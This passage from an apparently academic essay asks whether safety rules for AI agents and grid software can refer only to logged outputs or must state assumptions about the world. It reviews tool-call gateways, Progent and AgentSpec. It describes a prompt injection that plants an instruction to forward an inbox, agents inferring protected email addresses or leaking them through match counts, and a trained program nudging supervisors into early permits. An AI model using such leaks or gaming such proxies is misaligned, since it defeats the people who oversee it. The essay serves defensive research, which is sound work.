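The second premise faces a better objection. Suppose the grid program uses a secret key to authenticate its commands to the switches, and it prints the key on a public status page. The harm seems complete as soon as the key appears. The bad event is in the trace itself, so a rule about traces can refer to it directly.

Whether a key is secret depends on facts about the world. The same characters are harmless if the operator replaced the key last week, or if nobody outside the control room can open the page where they appear. The operator fears that an outsider will be able to forge a command. The program also cannot tell who is reading. Similarly, Easterbrook (2004) notes in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, that a machine cannot know whether the person typing a password is the person authorised to use it. The rule "never reveal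 the key to an outsider" therefore mentions facts beyond the interface.

But the objector can leave out the readers and require only that the key never appear in the output. An operator can adopt this condition on traces as the requirement itself. The requirement R and the interface specification S are then the same, and no domain assumption W is needed to get from one to the other. Jackson allows for such overlaps, although he regards them as accidental.

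This rule misses disguised leaks. A program could print the key backwards, or leak one character a day through the last digits of its timestamps. A stricter rule, which computer scientists call noninterference, requires the public output to be the same whatever the key is. Testers can check this by comparing runs of the program with different keys, without knowing anything about the readers. However, the rule also forbids the program from sending an authenticated command over any line that outsiders can tap, because the authentication code depends on the key. The operator will want an exception for those codes, and the case for it rests on a claim about what eavesdroppers can compute, namely that they cannot work out the key from the codes.

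The second premise is false for some requirements, so the argument fails for those. If an operator wants the key to stay off the page, the requirement can mention only the interface. But a requirement that nobody be able to forge a command to line 7 must mention more than the interface, because forgery also depends on who has access to the control room. The same is true of a requirement that protects the repair crew, because nobody objects to the words "energise line 7" themselves, and a training manual may print them on every page.

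### Which worlds count

Line 7 seems to establish the third premise, but one can object that the premise proves too much. For any trace, one can imagine a world where it causes harm. Somebody might have wired a bomb to go off when the status page reads "all normal". If such worlds count, no machine could be safe.

Only the worlds that W allows count, and I will call these admitted worlds. An engineer can assume that there is no such bomb and write the assumption down for others to challenge, but she cannot assume that crews never work on lines, because they do. Whether the third premise is true therefore depends on the stated W, and nobody can tell by studying the traces.

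Whether the messages an agent has received justify an action can depend on the assumptions made about the world. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) gives an example in which several agents in a network each start with a number, and one of them has to print the largest. If no number can exceed 100, that agent can print as soon as it sees a 100. If there is no such limit, it may have to hear from others. Even after it has collected the numbers of all four agents in the network, it cannot safely print if, for all it can tell, a fifth agent exists.

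Someone might also reply that at least one trace is harmless in every world, namely silence. A program that never sends the command electrocutes nobody. But suppose line 7 also feeds a hospital whose backup generator is failing. Silence now leads to harm if the hospital needs the line, and the command leads to harm if the crew is on it. If the trace contains no information about either, the program has no safe option. (This counts the hospital's loss as harm. If the baseline is doing nothing, as on one version of the counterfactual account, silence never harms anybody.)

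Engineers of control software have met a milder form of this problem. Patcas, Lawford and Maibaum (2015), in *Implementability of requirements in the four-variable model*, describe a converter that turns a voltage between 0 and 5 volts into a whole number, with an accuracy of 0.02 volts either way. The reading 127 can stand for 2.47, 2.49 or 2.51 volts. If the requirement demands a different response to each of these voltages, any response to that reading is wrong for some of them, so no software can meet the requirement. The usual fix is to add a tolerance that makes one response acceptable for neighbouring voltages. That doesn't work for line 7, since no command is approximately right for both the crew and the hospital. The designers have to put more information into the trace or change the equipment.

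### Adding a permit

A permit is the obvious way to put more information into the trace. The crew's supervisor could file one electronically when everybody is off the line, and the program would be allowed to send "energise line 7" only if it had received a permit for line 7 that it had not already used. This rule is an interface-level invariant, so a checker needs only the log. Monday's and Tuesday's traces now differ, because only Monday's contains a permit.

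| Trace | Line clear | Crew touching the line |
|---|---|---|
| No command | Harmless | Harmless |
| Energise | Harmless | Harmful |
| Permit, then energise | Harmless | Harmful |

The last two rows are identical because a permit doesn't change what electricity does to a person. The permit protects the crew only if the combination in the bottom right-hand corner never occurs, and whether it occurs depends on people.

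A worker can be killed even if every permit is true when the supervisor files it. Suppose she counts heads at 14:00, finds everybody on the ground and files the permit. At 14:03 a worker climbs back up for a spanner, and at 14:04 the program sends the command to switch on the line and he dies. The program has obeyed the invariant, because its log held a valid permit. The safety argument also needs the claim that once the supervisor has filed a permit, nobody touches the line until it has been switched on and made dead again.

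Such claims hold in some places and not in others. Easterbrook considers a building with a password lock meant to admit only authorised people. The lock works in an office, where staff remember their passwords and keep them private. The same software fails in a care home, where residents cannot remember their passwords and share them. Jackson describes a hospital emergency department where logging in takes 15 to 30 seconds and treatment is often extremely urgent. A few staff log in at the start of the shift and log out at the end, and everybody uses their computers in between. Each login is genuine, but it no longer shows who opened a patient's record. A crew in a hurry to restore power has a similar reason to file the permit while the last worker is still climbing down.

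The machine may also change the human habits it relies on. Jackson says that domain assumptions must describe the world as it will be once the machine is operating, and he warns that how human habits will change is notoriously hard to predict. Perhaps, before the program was installed, a human operator always telephoned the crew before switching on a line. The call would have alerted the operator to the man with the spanner. If the calls stop because the permit seems to make them unnecessary, an assumption that was true for years becomes false once the program is installed.

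Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for harm may track actual harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once an AI system optimises for the proxy. Suppose the grid program is trained with a score for restoring power quickly, and it can send messages to supervisors. It might learn that frequent reminders produce earlier permits. It would then still satisfy the permit rule, but the permits would be weaker evidence that the line is clear.

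Designers can add a second signature or a camera that counts heads. Each prevents some accidents but adds an assumption, such as that the second signatory actually looks or that the camera covers the whole line. Padlocks instead make the command harmless even when the crew is on the line, which changes the right-hand column of the table. Each worker puts a padlock on the switch before going up and removes it after coming down, so the switch cannot close while anyone is up there. This assumes that everyone uses a padlock and that the switch has no other way to close, but it still works if someone goes back for a spanner without telling anyone, provided he puts his padlock back first.

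### Sound and permissive invariants

The argument's last step is logical, and short proofs can make it exact. Let T be the set of traces, each ending with the latest command, and let A be the set of admitted worlds. Let H be the set of pairs (t, w) such that trace t leads to harm in world w. Here "harm" could mean a hazard, a loss or an outcome worse than a baseline. An invariant I is the set of traces it permits.

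An invariant is *sound* if it permits no trace that is harmful in any admitted world:

t ∈ I and w ∈ A ⇒ (t, w) ∉ H

An invariant is *permissive* if it permits every trace that would be harmless in the actual world. Designers have to write the invariant without knowing which admitted world is actual, so they need it to be permissive whichever one is.

If a trace is harmful in one admitted world and harmless in another, no invariant is both sound and permissive in every admitted world.

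Proof: An invariant either permits t or forbids it. If it permits t, it is unsound because of w₁. If it forbids t, it is not permissive when w₂ is actual. ∎

The word "whichever" matters because, if a crew happened to be on line 7 at all times, a rule that forbade the command would be both sound and permissive, but only by luck.

*Paralysis.* Suppose every useful trace is harmful in some admitted world. Then every sound invariant forbids every useful trace.

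Proof: Take any useful trace t. Some admitted world w has (t, w) ∈ H, so an invariant that permitted t would be unsound. ∎

Without permits, a trace for line 7 is useful only if it contains the command to switch it on, and W must include the possibility that a crew is on the line at any time. The only sound rule is therefore never to switch the line on, which leaves the village without power.

Between these extremes there is a best sound invariant, which contains all the others:

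I* = {t ∈ T : (t, w) ∉ H for every w ∈ A}

I* contains exactly the traces that are harmless in every admitted world. Excluding a world never removes a trace from I* and may add some. If the assumptions exclude every world where somebody returns to the line after a permit, then I* includes "permit, then energise", and the program can do its job. Each such assumption lets the program do more, but if the assumption is false, a permitted trace could cause harm.

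Researchers in several fields have found versions of the same trade-off. Patcas and colleagues work out when any acceptable software exists for given requirements and hardware, and derive the least restrictive specification for it. They assume that bad things will happen whenever the specification allows them, and reject the "angelic" view that software is acceptable if things go well when everyone makes the right choices. The definition of soundness makes the same pessimistic assumption about worlds. In the theory of controllers that observe only some of a system's events, *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) uses the term "lookalike" for two sequences of events that the controller cannot tell apart. The condition it studies compares lookalikes only within a chosen background set, and a smaller set makes the condition easier to meet, just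 as a smaller A makes I* larger.

The closest published result to the trade-off proof is a theorem of Moses. If a condition must be true whenever an agent performs an action, then the agent must *know* the condition is true whenever it performs the action. In this technical sense, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every admitted situation in which the agent has the same information. The theorem holds because if an agent acts without knowing the condition is true, then the condition is false in some admitted situation in which the agent has the same information. Since the agent's information determines what it does, it acts in that situation too, which violates the requirement.

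Moses illustrates the theorem with a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. One day it loses its connection to the bank and turns away Alice, who has plenty. A rule that paid her without the connection would also pay customers with empty accounts. The machine's rule is sound but not permissive, so Alice makes a wasted trip. Similarly, line 7 could be clear but stay dead because the supervisor's phone has no signal.

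The theorem requires that the agent's information determine whether it acts, and *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) restates the theorem for processes that follow deterministic protocols. The trade-off proof doesn't need this condition because it is about what a rule permits, not what a particular machine does, so it also applies to an AI system that chooses its commands partly at random.

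A definition of soundness that tolerates small risks still needs a claim about the world. The proofs treat any possible harm as forbidden, but real operators accept some risk, so soundness could instead require that the probability of harm stay below some limit ε. This change is reasonable and can allow useful traces that the strict definition forbids. But the probability that somebody is on line 7 after a permit depends on crews and their habits, so an operator cannot work it out from the form of the command.

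### Three readings of "must mention the world"

The claim that a safety property must mention the world can mean three different things:

1. The requirement must mention the world.
2. The correctness argument must contain a statement about the world.
3. The run-time checker must hold a model of the world.

The argument establishes the first two wherever its second and third premises hold. It does not establish the third.

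The requirement for line 7 is that nobody touches the line while it is live. No condition on traces can replace it, because the original Monday and Tuesday would either both satisfy the condition or both violate it, and the operator wants to distinguish them. If the operator adopted the permit rule as the requirement, the afternoon when the man went back for his spanner would count as a success.

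A correctness argument needs more than the permit rule to prove that nobody touches a live line. If the rule were enough, nobody would touch a live line in any course of events in which the program obeys it. In the spanner incident, the program obeyed the rule and a man touched a live line. A valid proof therefore needs another premise that rules out this incident. Since the program did exactly what the rule requires, that premise has to be about the crew.

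Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models into six levels, and the most demanding, Level 5, is an apparent exception. It has no world model, and the specification has to hold in every possible world. The paralysis proof shows that, under this standard, the program must never switch the line on. Even that would not guarantee the requirement, because a neighbouring company might energise the line from the other end. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest Level 5 for parts such as sensors and say that nobody will be able to apply the same rigour to social phenomena, which surely include the way crews treat permits.

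The statement about the world can be simple. For the permit rule, it takes a few sentences about when supervisors file permits, what crews do afterwards, and who else can energise the line. The argument shows only that the proof needs enough premises about the world to reach its conclusion, although some requirements do need the large simulation that the term "world model" suggests.

The checker needs even less, only one bit per line, which it sets when a permit arrives and clears when the command goes out. It blocks the command if the bit is not set. It does not represent crews, poles or voltages. Like the turnstile's controller, it depends only on past events at the interface, so programmers can judge whether the software is adequate without mentioning the world or the customer's requirement, as Jackson notes. Easterbrook treats this check as separate from the proof that W and S together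 guarantee R. Only that proof uses facts about the world, and engineers can do it at design time.

Moses's theorem is consistent with this, although it requires the checker to "know" that the line is clear. In his sense, an outside observer ascribes knowledge to a device, and the device does not have to compute it. He gives the example of a bedside lamp. When the switch is off, it knows that the lamp is dark, because the lamp is dark in every admitted situation in which the switch is off. When the switch is on, it knows that the lamp is lit only if the assumptions rule out a burnt-out bulb. Similarly, for the same checker, a stored permit amounts to knowledge that the line is clear if and only if W rules out workers who go back up.

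A checker with a detailed model of the line and the crew faces the same trade-off if it sees only the same trace. The proof covers every rule that depends only on the trace, including one that runs an enormous simulation. If the log is the same on Monday and Tuesday, the simulation has the same information about the crew on both days. It could estimate that a crew is probably absent, which would help an operator who accepts a small risk, but it needs another input, such as a permit or a camera, to tell the two days apart.

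There are still practical reasons to run a model alongside the machine. The set I* may have no short description, so that calculating each command's effects is the only feasible way to decide whether to permit it. Software can also compare the model's predictions with what happens. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate and switching to a trustworthy backup if they appear, because just turning off something like a car's controller mid-journey would be dangerous. These reasons depend on the particular system and its equipment, and an engineer could accept all four steps of the argument and still decide that one bit per line is enough.

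## The case for interface-level invariants

People who build safeguards for AI agents usually choose the small checker, and not only for convenience. In the strongest version of their position, people who know the relevant part of the world, such as line crews or network engineers, choose an interface-level invariant and write down why. From then on, everyone who builds, verifies, runs or audits the machine works with the invariant alone. Facts about the world justify the invariant but don't appear in it.

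The guarantee from an interface-level invariant holds whatever happens inside the AI component, because the checker examines only the component's outputs. The same limits therefore apply to an agent that an attacker has manipulated and to one that works perfectly. Two auditors who run the check on the same log will also get the same answer, whereas two engineers with different network models can disagree in good faith about whether a schedule will cause a blackout. It remains unclear how many facts about the world the choice of invariant relies on, and how long those facts stay true.

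### Rules on tool calls

A language model produces only text. An AI agent acts when other software reads that text and carries out a *tool call*, a named operation with arguments, such as "refund order 1182, $40". *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, by engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), argues that controls belong at this point because the model has no other route to the outside world. The AWS service puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway blocks every call unless a rule permits it, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. The service has been generally available since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

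The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language for authorisation. Its designers left out loops and stored state, so each check finishes quickly and identical requests always get the same decision. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a company lets only one user, John, process refunds, and limits each refund to $500 or less. The rule permits a call to the refund tool when the user's name tag is "John" and the amount is below 500.

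| Tool call | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| John refunds $499 for returned goods | Permit | What the company wanted |
| Mary refunds $20 | Block | What the company wanted |
| John refunds $500 for returned goods | Block | The company would have allowed it |
| John refunds $499 to a customer who kept the goods | Permit | The company loses $499 |
| John refunds $499 twice on one order | Permit | The company loses $499 |

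The $500 refund fails because "$500 or less" became "less than 500" in the rule. That mistake lies entirely at the interface and errs on the safe side, and a reviewer can find it by comparing the rule with the written requirement. The last two calls satisfy both of the company's stated requirements, so comparing the rule with the requirements would not reveal them.

A checker at the interface that remembers earlier calls can prevent the double refund by refusing the second call. Zhou and Zhang (2026) discuss a similar case in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of this field. A user authorises the purchase of one item, the agent delegates to two purchasing agents, and each buys one item within its own limit. Their solution is a shared record in which an agent reserves the purchase before making it, with the check and the reservation as one indivisible step. If a purchase request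 times out, however, the record doesn't show whether the shop completed it, and somebody has to ask the shop.

The case of the customer who kept the goods is similar to that of the crew on line 7. Whether a refund is correct depends on whether the goods are back in the warehouse, so the designers would have to make a warehouse record available at the interface and trust that it is accurate.

Because a rule is a formula, software can prove facts about it that hold for every possible call. In an example from AWS, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and someone edits it so that the exclusion applies only to orders above 200 units. The added condition makes the rule look stricter, but the analysis shows that the new rule permits more, including an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old one blocked. Nobody can run a comparable analysis on a language model's reasoning.

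### Measured results

Several groups have measured how much such rules help. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an agent that reads a user's email. The user asks it to carry out a to-do list from Alice. The tasks are to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's own account on Slack, a messaging service. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker.

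Progent begins with a policy that permits only the search for Alice's email. As the agent learns more, a second language model proposes changes to the policy. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution, then checks whether the proposed policy would permit any call that the current one blocks. If so, somebody has to approve the change. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically. Even if the planted instruction fools the second model into proposing to let the agent send email, the solver flags the proposal as an expansion.

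Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks. To imitate a careless user, they set the approver to accept every expansion. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed its ordinary tasks about as often as before. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had little to do.

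Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, write each rule as a triggering event, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. In one test, they gave hazardous household instructions to an agent that controls a robotic arm. The agent carried out between 0% and 79% of them without rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with rules. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26% with the rules.

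Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss of useful work in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. They placed a boundary between agents and simulated versions of two systems for tracking work requests. The boundary could block a call, narrow a query, or remove confidential fields from a reply before the agent saw it. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in the agent's answer, or the agent completed a forbidden change.

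Agents that had the rules only as written instructions failed in 57.6% of trials, compared with 0.2% when the boundary was added. But the share of trials in which the agent did what the user asked fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of that drop was intended, because 12 of the 71 tasks required something that the policy blocks or holds for approval. Without the boundary, agents often broke a rule while doing what the user asked, and adding it raised the share of trials that were both useful and safe from 22.0% to 58.9%. Millstone and colleagues chose tasks on which the policy should take effect, so the experiment doesn't show how much the boundary would interfere with ordinary work.

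These large effects show that a checker outside the model works far better than instructions to the model for harms that can be described as a tool call or a protected value. The experiments provide less evidence about harms further downstream. They mostly count events in the log or in a simulated system, so a rule that let agents overload a side street would still get a perfect score.

### A firewall between two problems

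One reply to this worry is that it is somebody else's responsibility. The classic statement of this view is Edsger Dijkstra's *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), which describes a program as an abstract symbol manipulator that becomes concrete when someone supplies a computer to run it. Dijkstra says a program is only half a conjecture. The other half is its specification, and the programmer's task is to prove that the program meets the specification. He wanted first-year students to learn this with a programming language that nobody had implemented on campus, so that they couldn't test their programs.

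*Communications of the ACM* printed a debate on the talk, *Teaching Computing Science*, with critiques by colleagues and a closing reply by Dijkstra. In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, Jackson quotes a passage from that reply, dated December 1989, in which Dijkstra calls the specification "a logical 'firewall' between two different concerns". These are the "pleasantness problem", whether a machine that meets the specification is the one we want, and the "correctness problem", how to design a machine that meets it. Dijkstra assigned the first to psychology and experiment, and the second to symbol manipulation.

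Applied to AI agents, the firewall divides responsibility clearly. The refund company chooses the rule, the gateway enforces it, and the company bears any loss from an unwise rule. Millstone and colleagues build this division into their design. The party responsible for a data source writes a policy that limits what any agent may do, and whoever builds an agent can only narrow it. They concede that their checks can find faulty rules but not a valid rule that fails to express what the organisation intended.

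Jackson rejects the firewall. He points out that even a program to print the first thousand primes needs an author who knows what a prime is, so its specification already relies on knowledge of the subject. For systems that act on the physical world, he thinks a clean separation is "simply impossible". Programs affect one another through the world as well as through messages. Suppose one program heats a room and another reads a thermometer and opens the windows. Each can defeat the other's purpose without sending it a message. Jackson judges a radiotherapy system by whether patients receive the prescribed doses in the right places, which nobody can establish by examining the software.

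A defender can answer that Jackson describes how engineers should design, whereas the firewall concerns what a proof must cover. Jackson's own framework supports this answer, since programmers can check a program against the interface specification S without knowing why the customer wants that behavior. A designer who worries about the two heating programs can add the thermometer reading to the interface so that S can include it.

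However, Dijkstra's two problems leave out a third, which is deriving the specification from assumptions about the world. The turnstile at the zoo had to lock within 760 milliseconds. That number comes from the hydraulics of the barrier, by a deduction that uses the domain assumptions W, and not from anyone's preferences or from checking the program against its specification. The deduction is symbol manipulation, just as a correctness proof is, but its premises are about the world. The firewall protects the programmer's proof, but it gives no reason to leave this other proof undone. Calling everything on the far side "pleasantness" also understates failures that can kill a worker.

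### Bits through wires

Jackson grants that specialists build good compilers, file systems and databases, because the developers can easily imagine the users' needs and the physical world is "safely out of sight". His contrasting examples include systems to control a nuclear power station or an electricity grid. A defender of interface-level invariants can argue from this that such invariants are sufficient wherever the relevant world is itself made of digital parts.

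ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has moved towards that kind of world. It first focused on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment such as energy networks. In November 2025 its director, David Dalrymple, who is also the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, explained a change of course in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. The programme cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for its workflow. Every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. The programme would instead broaden its mathematical assurance toolkit to cover software, hardware and other areas.

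As a first demonstration, Dalrymple favoured a formally verified firewall (in the ordinary sense of a device that filters network traffic). Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send over the internet what they once sent over dedicated wires, which exposes them to attack. He had come to expect AI to change society sooner, so the programme needed earlier results, and work on information technology gets feedback much faster. He also wanted tools to help people oversee AI systems during long research tasks. Neither reason for the pivot was that the physical world had proved too hard to model, so the pivot is weak evidence on whether it is.

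The argument about bounded domains appears in *Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity* (2026), the programme's May call for proposals, which offered £20 million for verified security software. The call defines "pure cyber" as "operations conducted by sending bits through wires", meaning the behaviour of code running on hardware reachable over a network. An attacker has to find an input that drives the system into a state its designers did not intend. If a proof shows that the system can only behave as specified, no such input exists. The space of attacks is therefore bounded, and engineers can in principle describe all of it.

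A programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, provides a good precedent. Its vehicle control systems hardened with formal methods, including one for a manned helicopter, withstood intensive attempts to break in. The obstacle has been the labour required. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years. ARIA hopes that AI will make such proofs much less laborious. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because a small program can check a proof regardless of how it was found.

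The definition's weakness is that a footnote excludes social engineering (tricking people), misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as a chip's power consumption. The programme estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from pure cyber. According to the call, a specification may also be incomplete and assumptions may fail in deployment, so the programme funds a separate team to attack each verified system.

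One of its example projects would verify software that decides which devices may connect to a private network. The proof would show that only authorised devices can reach each other, but it would treat the issuing of identities as a trusted input, so the guarantee would still depend on events the specification excludes. If a clerk enrols a thief's laptop, the thief can connect without violating the invariant.

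ARIA answers that the exclusions are deliberate, because every class of attack that a proof eliminates frees defenders to concentrate on the rest. This argument is sound for verified firewalls but applies poorly to dispatch or route guidance. A verified firewall can stop an outsider from sending "energise line 7", but on the Tuesday when the crew was on the line, the command came from the program authorised to send it. Permitted traffic can cause such harms even in a network that no attacker can enter.

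### Approved lists

Another reply is that nobody needs a model of the effects if experts have already approved the outputs. A board of specialists lists the outputs it considers safe, and a gatekeeper between the AI system and the equipment blocks everything else, including outputs the board never considered. The gatekeeper only has to check the list, so it needs no knowledge of medicine or electricity, and it works the same way however clever or badly motivated the AI system is.

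In a small example from AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues keep a robot from pouring water onto a laptop by listing the objects that may get wet, such as houseplants, and stopping the robot before it pours onto anything else. This rule works for most kitchens without referring to the hazards, which are property damage and electric shock.

A list of approved outputs stops working when the houseplant stands on top of the laptop, because the board approved a kind of object but the damage depends on the circumstances. Such a list is sound only if each approved output is harmless in every admitted world. Some outputs come close, such as a chemical that is harmless in any quantity a machine can make. "Energise line 7" is not harmless in every admitted world, but any board would have to approve it because the program could not do its job without it.

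The size of the list is a separate difficulty. If a schedule gives each of 100 power plants one of 300 output levels, there are more than 10²⁴⁷ possible schedules, far too many for a board to read. The board has to approve a description of a set instead, such as "every schedule that respects these limits". That description is again an invariant, and the board needs a model of the network to work out what all the schedules in the set would do.

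A list of approved outputs can contain conditions as well as items. An entry could read "line 7, after an unused permit", and a template could approve many outputs at once. Progent's rules name a tool and restrict its arguments, for example by permitting Slack messages only to the user's own account. The board can also review entries as circumstances change. These are good improvements, and the method suits any machine that has few useful outputs and whose dangers lie in the outputs themselves. But each condition the board adds depends on a fact about the world, and somebody has to notice when that fact changes. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same, so it would still match its entry on the list.

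Their remedy is an *effect contract*, an explicit description of the data each tool may read or send, who may receive it, and what the tool may change elsewhere. The checker would compare those effects, instead of the tool's name, with what the user approved. An effect contract is a machine-readable domain assumption about software. If it lists effects that the tool cannot produce, the checker may block useful work, and if it omits an effect, the checker may miss a violation.

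### Relays, interlocks and approvers

Physical systems rarely depend on one program. A protective relay measures the current in a power line and disconnects the line before an overload damages it. A machine may have an interlock that prevents dangerous movement while a guard is open. People follow procedures, and some of them telephone before they switch anything on. Because these other layers deal with the physical danger, the interface-level invariant only has to exclude nonsensical commands.

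The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine is the standard example of why these layers matter. Jackson recounts that software defects led it to give several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, but the designers of the Therac-25 relied more on software for this protection. Nancy Leveson's investigation of the accidents reports that the Therac-20 shared one of the fatal software errors, but on that machine the error blew fuses and injured nobody.

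Downstream safeguards save lives, and an argument for interface-level invariants can include them, but only as assumptions. "The relay will disconnect the line in time" and "the supervisor reads each request before approving it" are both statements about the world.

The AI system's behavior can also make these statements false. Suppose an interlock fails once in every 1,000 times an operator relies on it. Careful human operators relied on it once a year, so they had an average of one accident every 1,000 years. A program that has learned that the interlock will catch its mistakes may rely on it ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. With the same interlock and the same failure rate, there would be an average of between three and four accidents a year.

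Human approvers become less reliable as they review more actions. AWS warns that asking people to confirm too many actions causes approval fatigue, which Millstone and colleagues write can turn the approval step into a rubber stamp. A safeguard may also protect something other than what people care about. A relay, for example, protects a power line by disconnecting it, which cuts off power to the homes it supplies.

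The best answer is to make the safeguards visible at the interface. A log can record each time the relay or interlock acts, and an invariant can limit how often a program may trigger it before somebody investigates. Millstone and colleagues recommend that a rising volume of approval requests should prompt a review of the policy. Progent keeps the volume low by sending only policy expansions to a person. With these measures the defence is reasonable, but it depends on the whole system, not on the invariant alone.

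### Every possible world

The most ambitious reply is to choose invariants that need no assumptions about the world. This is Level 5, the highest level on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models.

| Level | What represents the world |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit; assumptions are implicit in how developers trained the system |
| 1 | A simulator that developers trained and cannot inspect |
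| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models that experts have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | No model; the specification must hold in all possible worlds |

The scale runs from weak assurance to strong, so Level 5 appeals to defenders of interface-level invariants. A property that holds in every world cannot fail because of a modelling error. Level 5 also appears to reverse the burden of proof, since a rule with no world model now looks like the most rigorous option rather than a shortcut.

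But the scale ranks how well people can justify their account of the world, so a specification without a world model doesn't automatically belong at the top. "No schedule lists more than 300 megawatts for Generator 14" holds in every world if the program is correct, but it doesn't cover whether a line will overheat. The rule is at Level 5 as a claim about schedules but only at Level 0 as a claim that the grid is safe, because whoever chose 300 relied on an account of the grid that nobody has written down. A useful rule that excluded physical harm in every possible world would usually run into the paralysis result for line 7, which left the program unable to send any command.

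Level 5 works for claims about the machine and its inputs. A proof can show that the permit checker never sends a command without an unused permit, whatever messages arrive and in whatever order. The proof covers inputs that no tester would think of and inputs that an attacker designs. It is usually practical to assume the worst about inputs, because the machine can reject a malformed message. The same assumption about effects would rule out every useful command, since each one has a bad effect in some imaginable world.

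Even these claims depend on the hardware that runs the code, as the Rowhammer attack shows. ARIA's call proposes to extend proofs from source code down to the compiled program and eventually the chip, because an attacker can work in any layer below the verified one. Claims about information are similarly narrow. Zhou and Zhang describe a system with machine-checked proofs that protected inputs can affect what an observer sees only in limited ways, and the proofs hold within the system's formal model. Millstone and colleagues guarantee only that a removed value was absent from one run, and stress that this doesn't show the answer was independent of that value.

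### What an optimiser does to an invariant

All five replies allow a small mismatch between the invariant and the harm it stands for. They rely on the assumption, often unstated, that the machine will seldom run into the mismatch. This assumption is usually wrong for a machine that optimises.

Suppose a program plans loads for lorries that cross a bridge. The bridge can carry 39.6 tonnes, but someone rounded the figure up, so the invariant allows loads of up to 40. If dispatchers used to choose loads spread evenly between 20 and 40 tonnes, about 2% of the lorries were too heavy for the bridge. A program that minimises the number of trips will fill every lorry to 40 tonnes whenever it has enough goods, so the same rounding error now makes every full lorry too heavy.

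This happens because limits exist where people would otherwise want to go further. If more load, power or speed is valuable, the best permitted plan tends to lie right at the limit the invariant sets. An optimiser can arrive at that plan without any information about the bridge or any bad intentions.

A similar effect occurs when the gap is somewhere in the middle of the permitted set. Suppose that one permitted plan in 1,000 is harmful, and that the harmful plans score better because they skip some costly precaution that the invariant fails to mention. A program that compares n permitted plans, drawn at random, and issues the one with the best score will issue a harmful plan with probability

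1 − 0.999ⁿ

Suppose 1 in 1,000 plans meets the specification but is unsafe. The chance of finding at least one such plan is 0.1% for a search that considers a single plan, 63% for 1,000 independent plans, and over 99% for 5,000. Better search therefore makes the machine more useful but also more likely to find the gap in the specification. Spot checks on randomly chosen plans would be misleading, since 999 out of 1,000 are fine.

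Millstone and colleagues found slight evidence of this. In 20 of their tasks, another AI model played an attacker who could rephrase its request after each reply, for up to 15 turns. Only two trials with both the written rules and the boundary counted as failures, and both came from these tasks, where the pressure was greatest. The agents had never received the protected email addresses but worked them out from a visible name and the way the company forms its addresses, so every call was within the rules. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate.

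In another trial, the agent searched on a hidden email field and reported how many records matched. Two addresses contained "@partner", one contained "yara" and one contained "singh". The boundary had removed the addresses from the replies, but the agent could still learn about them from the number of matches.

Shi and colleagues exclude a related problem from Progent's scope. An attacker can persuade an agent to choose the attacker's product over others the user would also accept. Each of these purchases is a permitted call, and the attacker influences only which one the agent makes.

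Defenders have a partial answer: optimisation can exploit only the parts that nobody has proved. If a proof shows that the checker enforces its rule on all inputs, no amount of search will find an input that gets past it. Dalrymple argues that when training AI systems, a proof checker's feedback is much harder to exploit than a set of tests, because a program must be correct in all cases, not just the tested ones. Optimisation can still exploit whatever the proof assumes. In its call, ARIA expects AI systems searching for proofs to find any flaw in the proof checkers, and it lists verifying those checkers among its priorities. Its projects run in eight-week cycles, each including a week for the separate team to attack what the others have built.

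The mismatch between the rule and the world is harder to exploit, because attackers need access to the world, or a good model of it, to find out what happens. To discover that the bridge is weak, they would have to send a heavy lorry across it or ask an engineer. The usual protection is a safety margin. A limit of 39 tonnes would keep every lorry safe and reduce each full load by one-fortieth. But someone has to measure the bridge to know that a one-tonne margin is enough.

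## Grid dispatch: limits on numbers and the lines they stand for

A power line has a load limit, much like the bridge. Engineers calculate it from facts about the line, and dispatch software must keep the load within it without having those facts. Operators have refined these limits over decades, the physics behind them is sound, and a computer can quickly check a whole schedule against them. If a condition on numbers can ever replace a statement about the world, it should work here.

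### How a schedule loads a line

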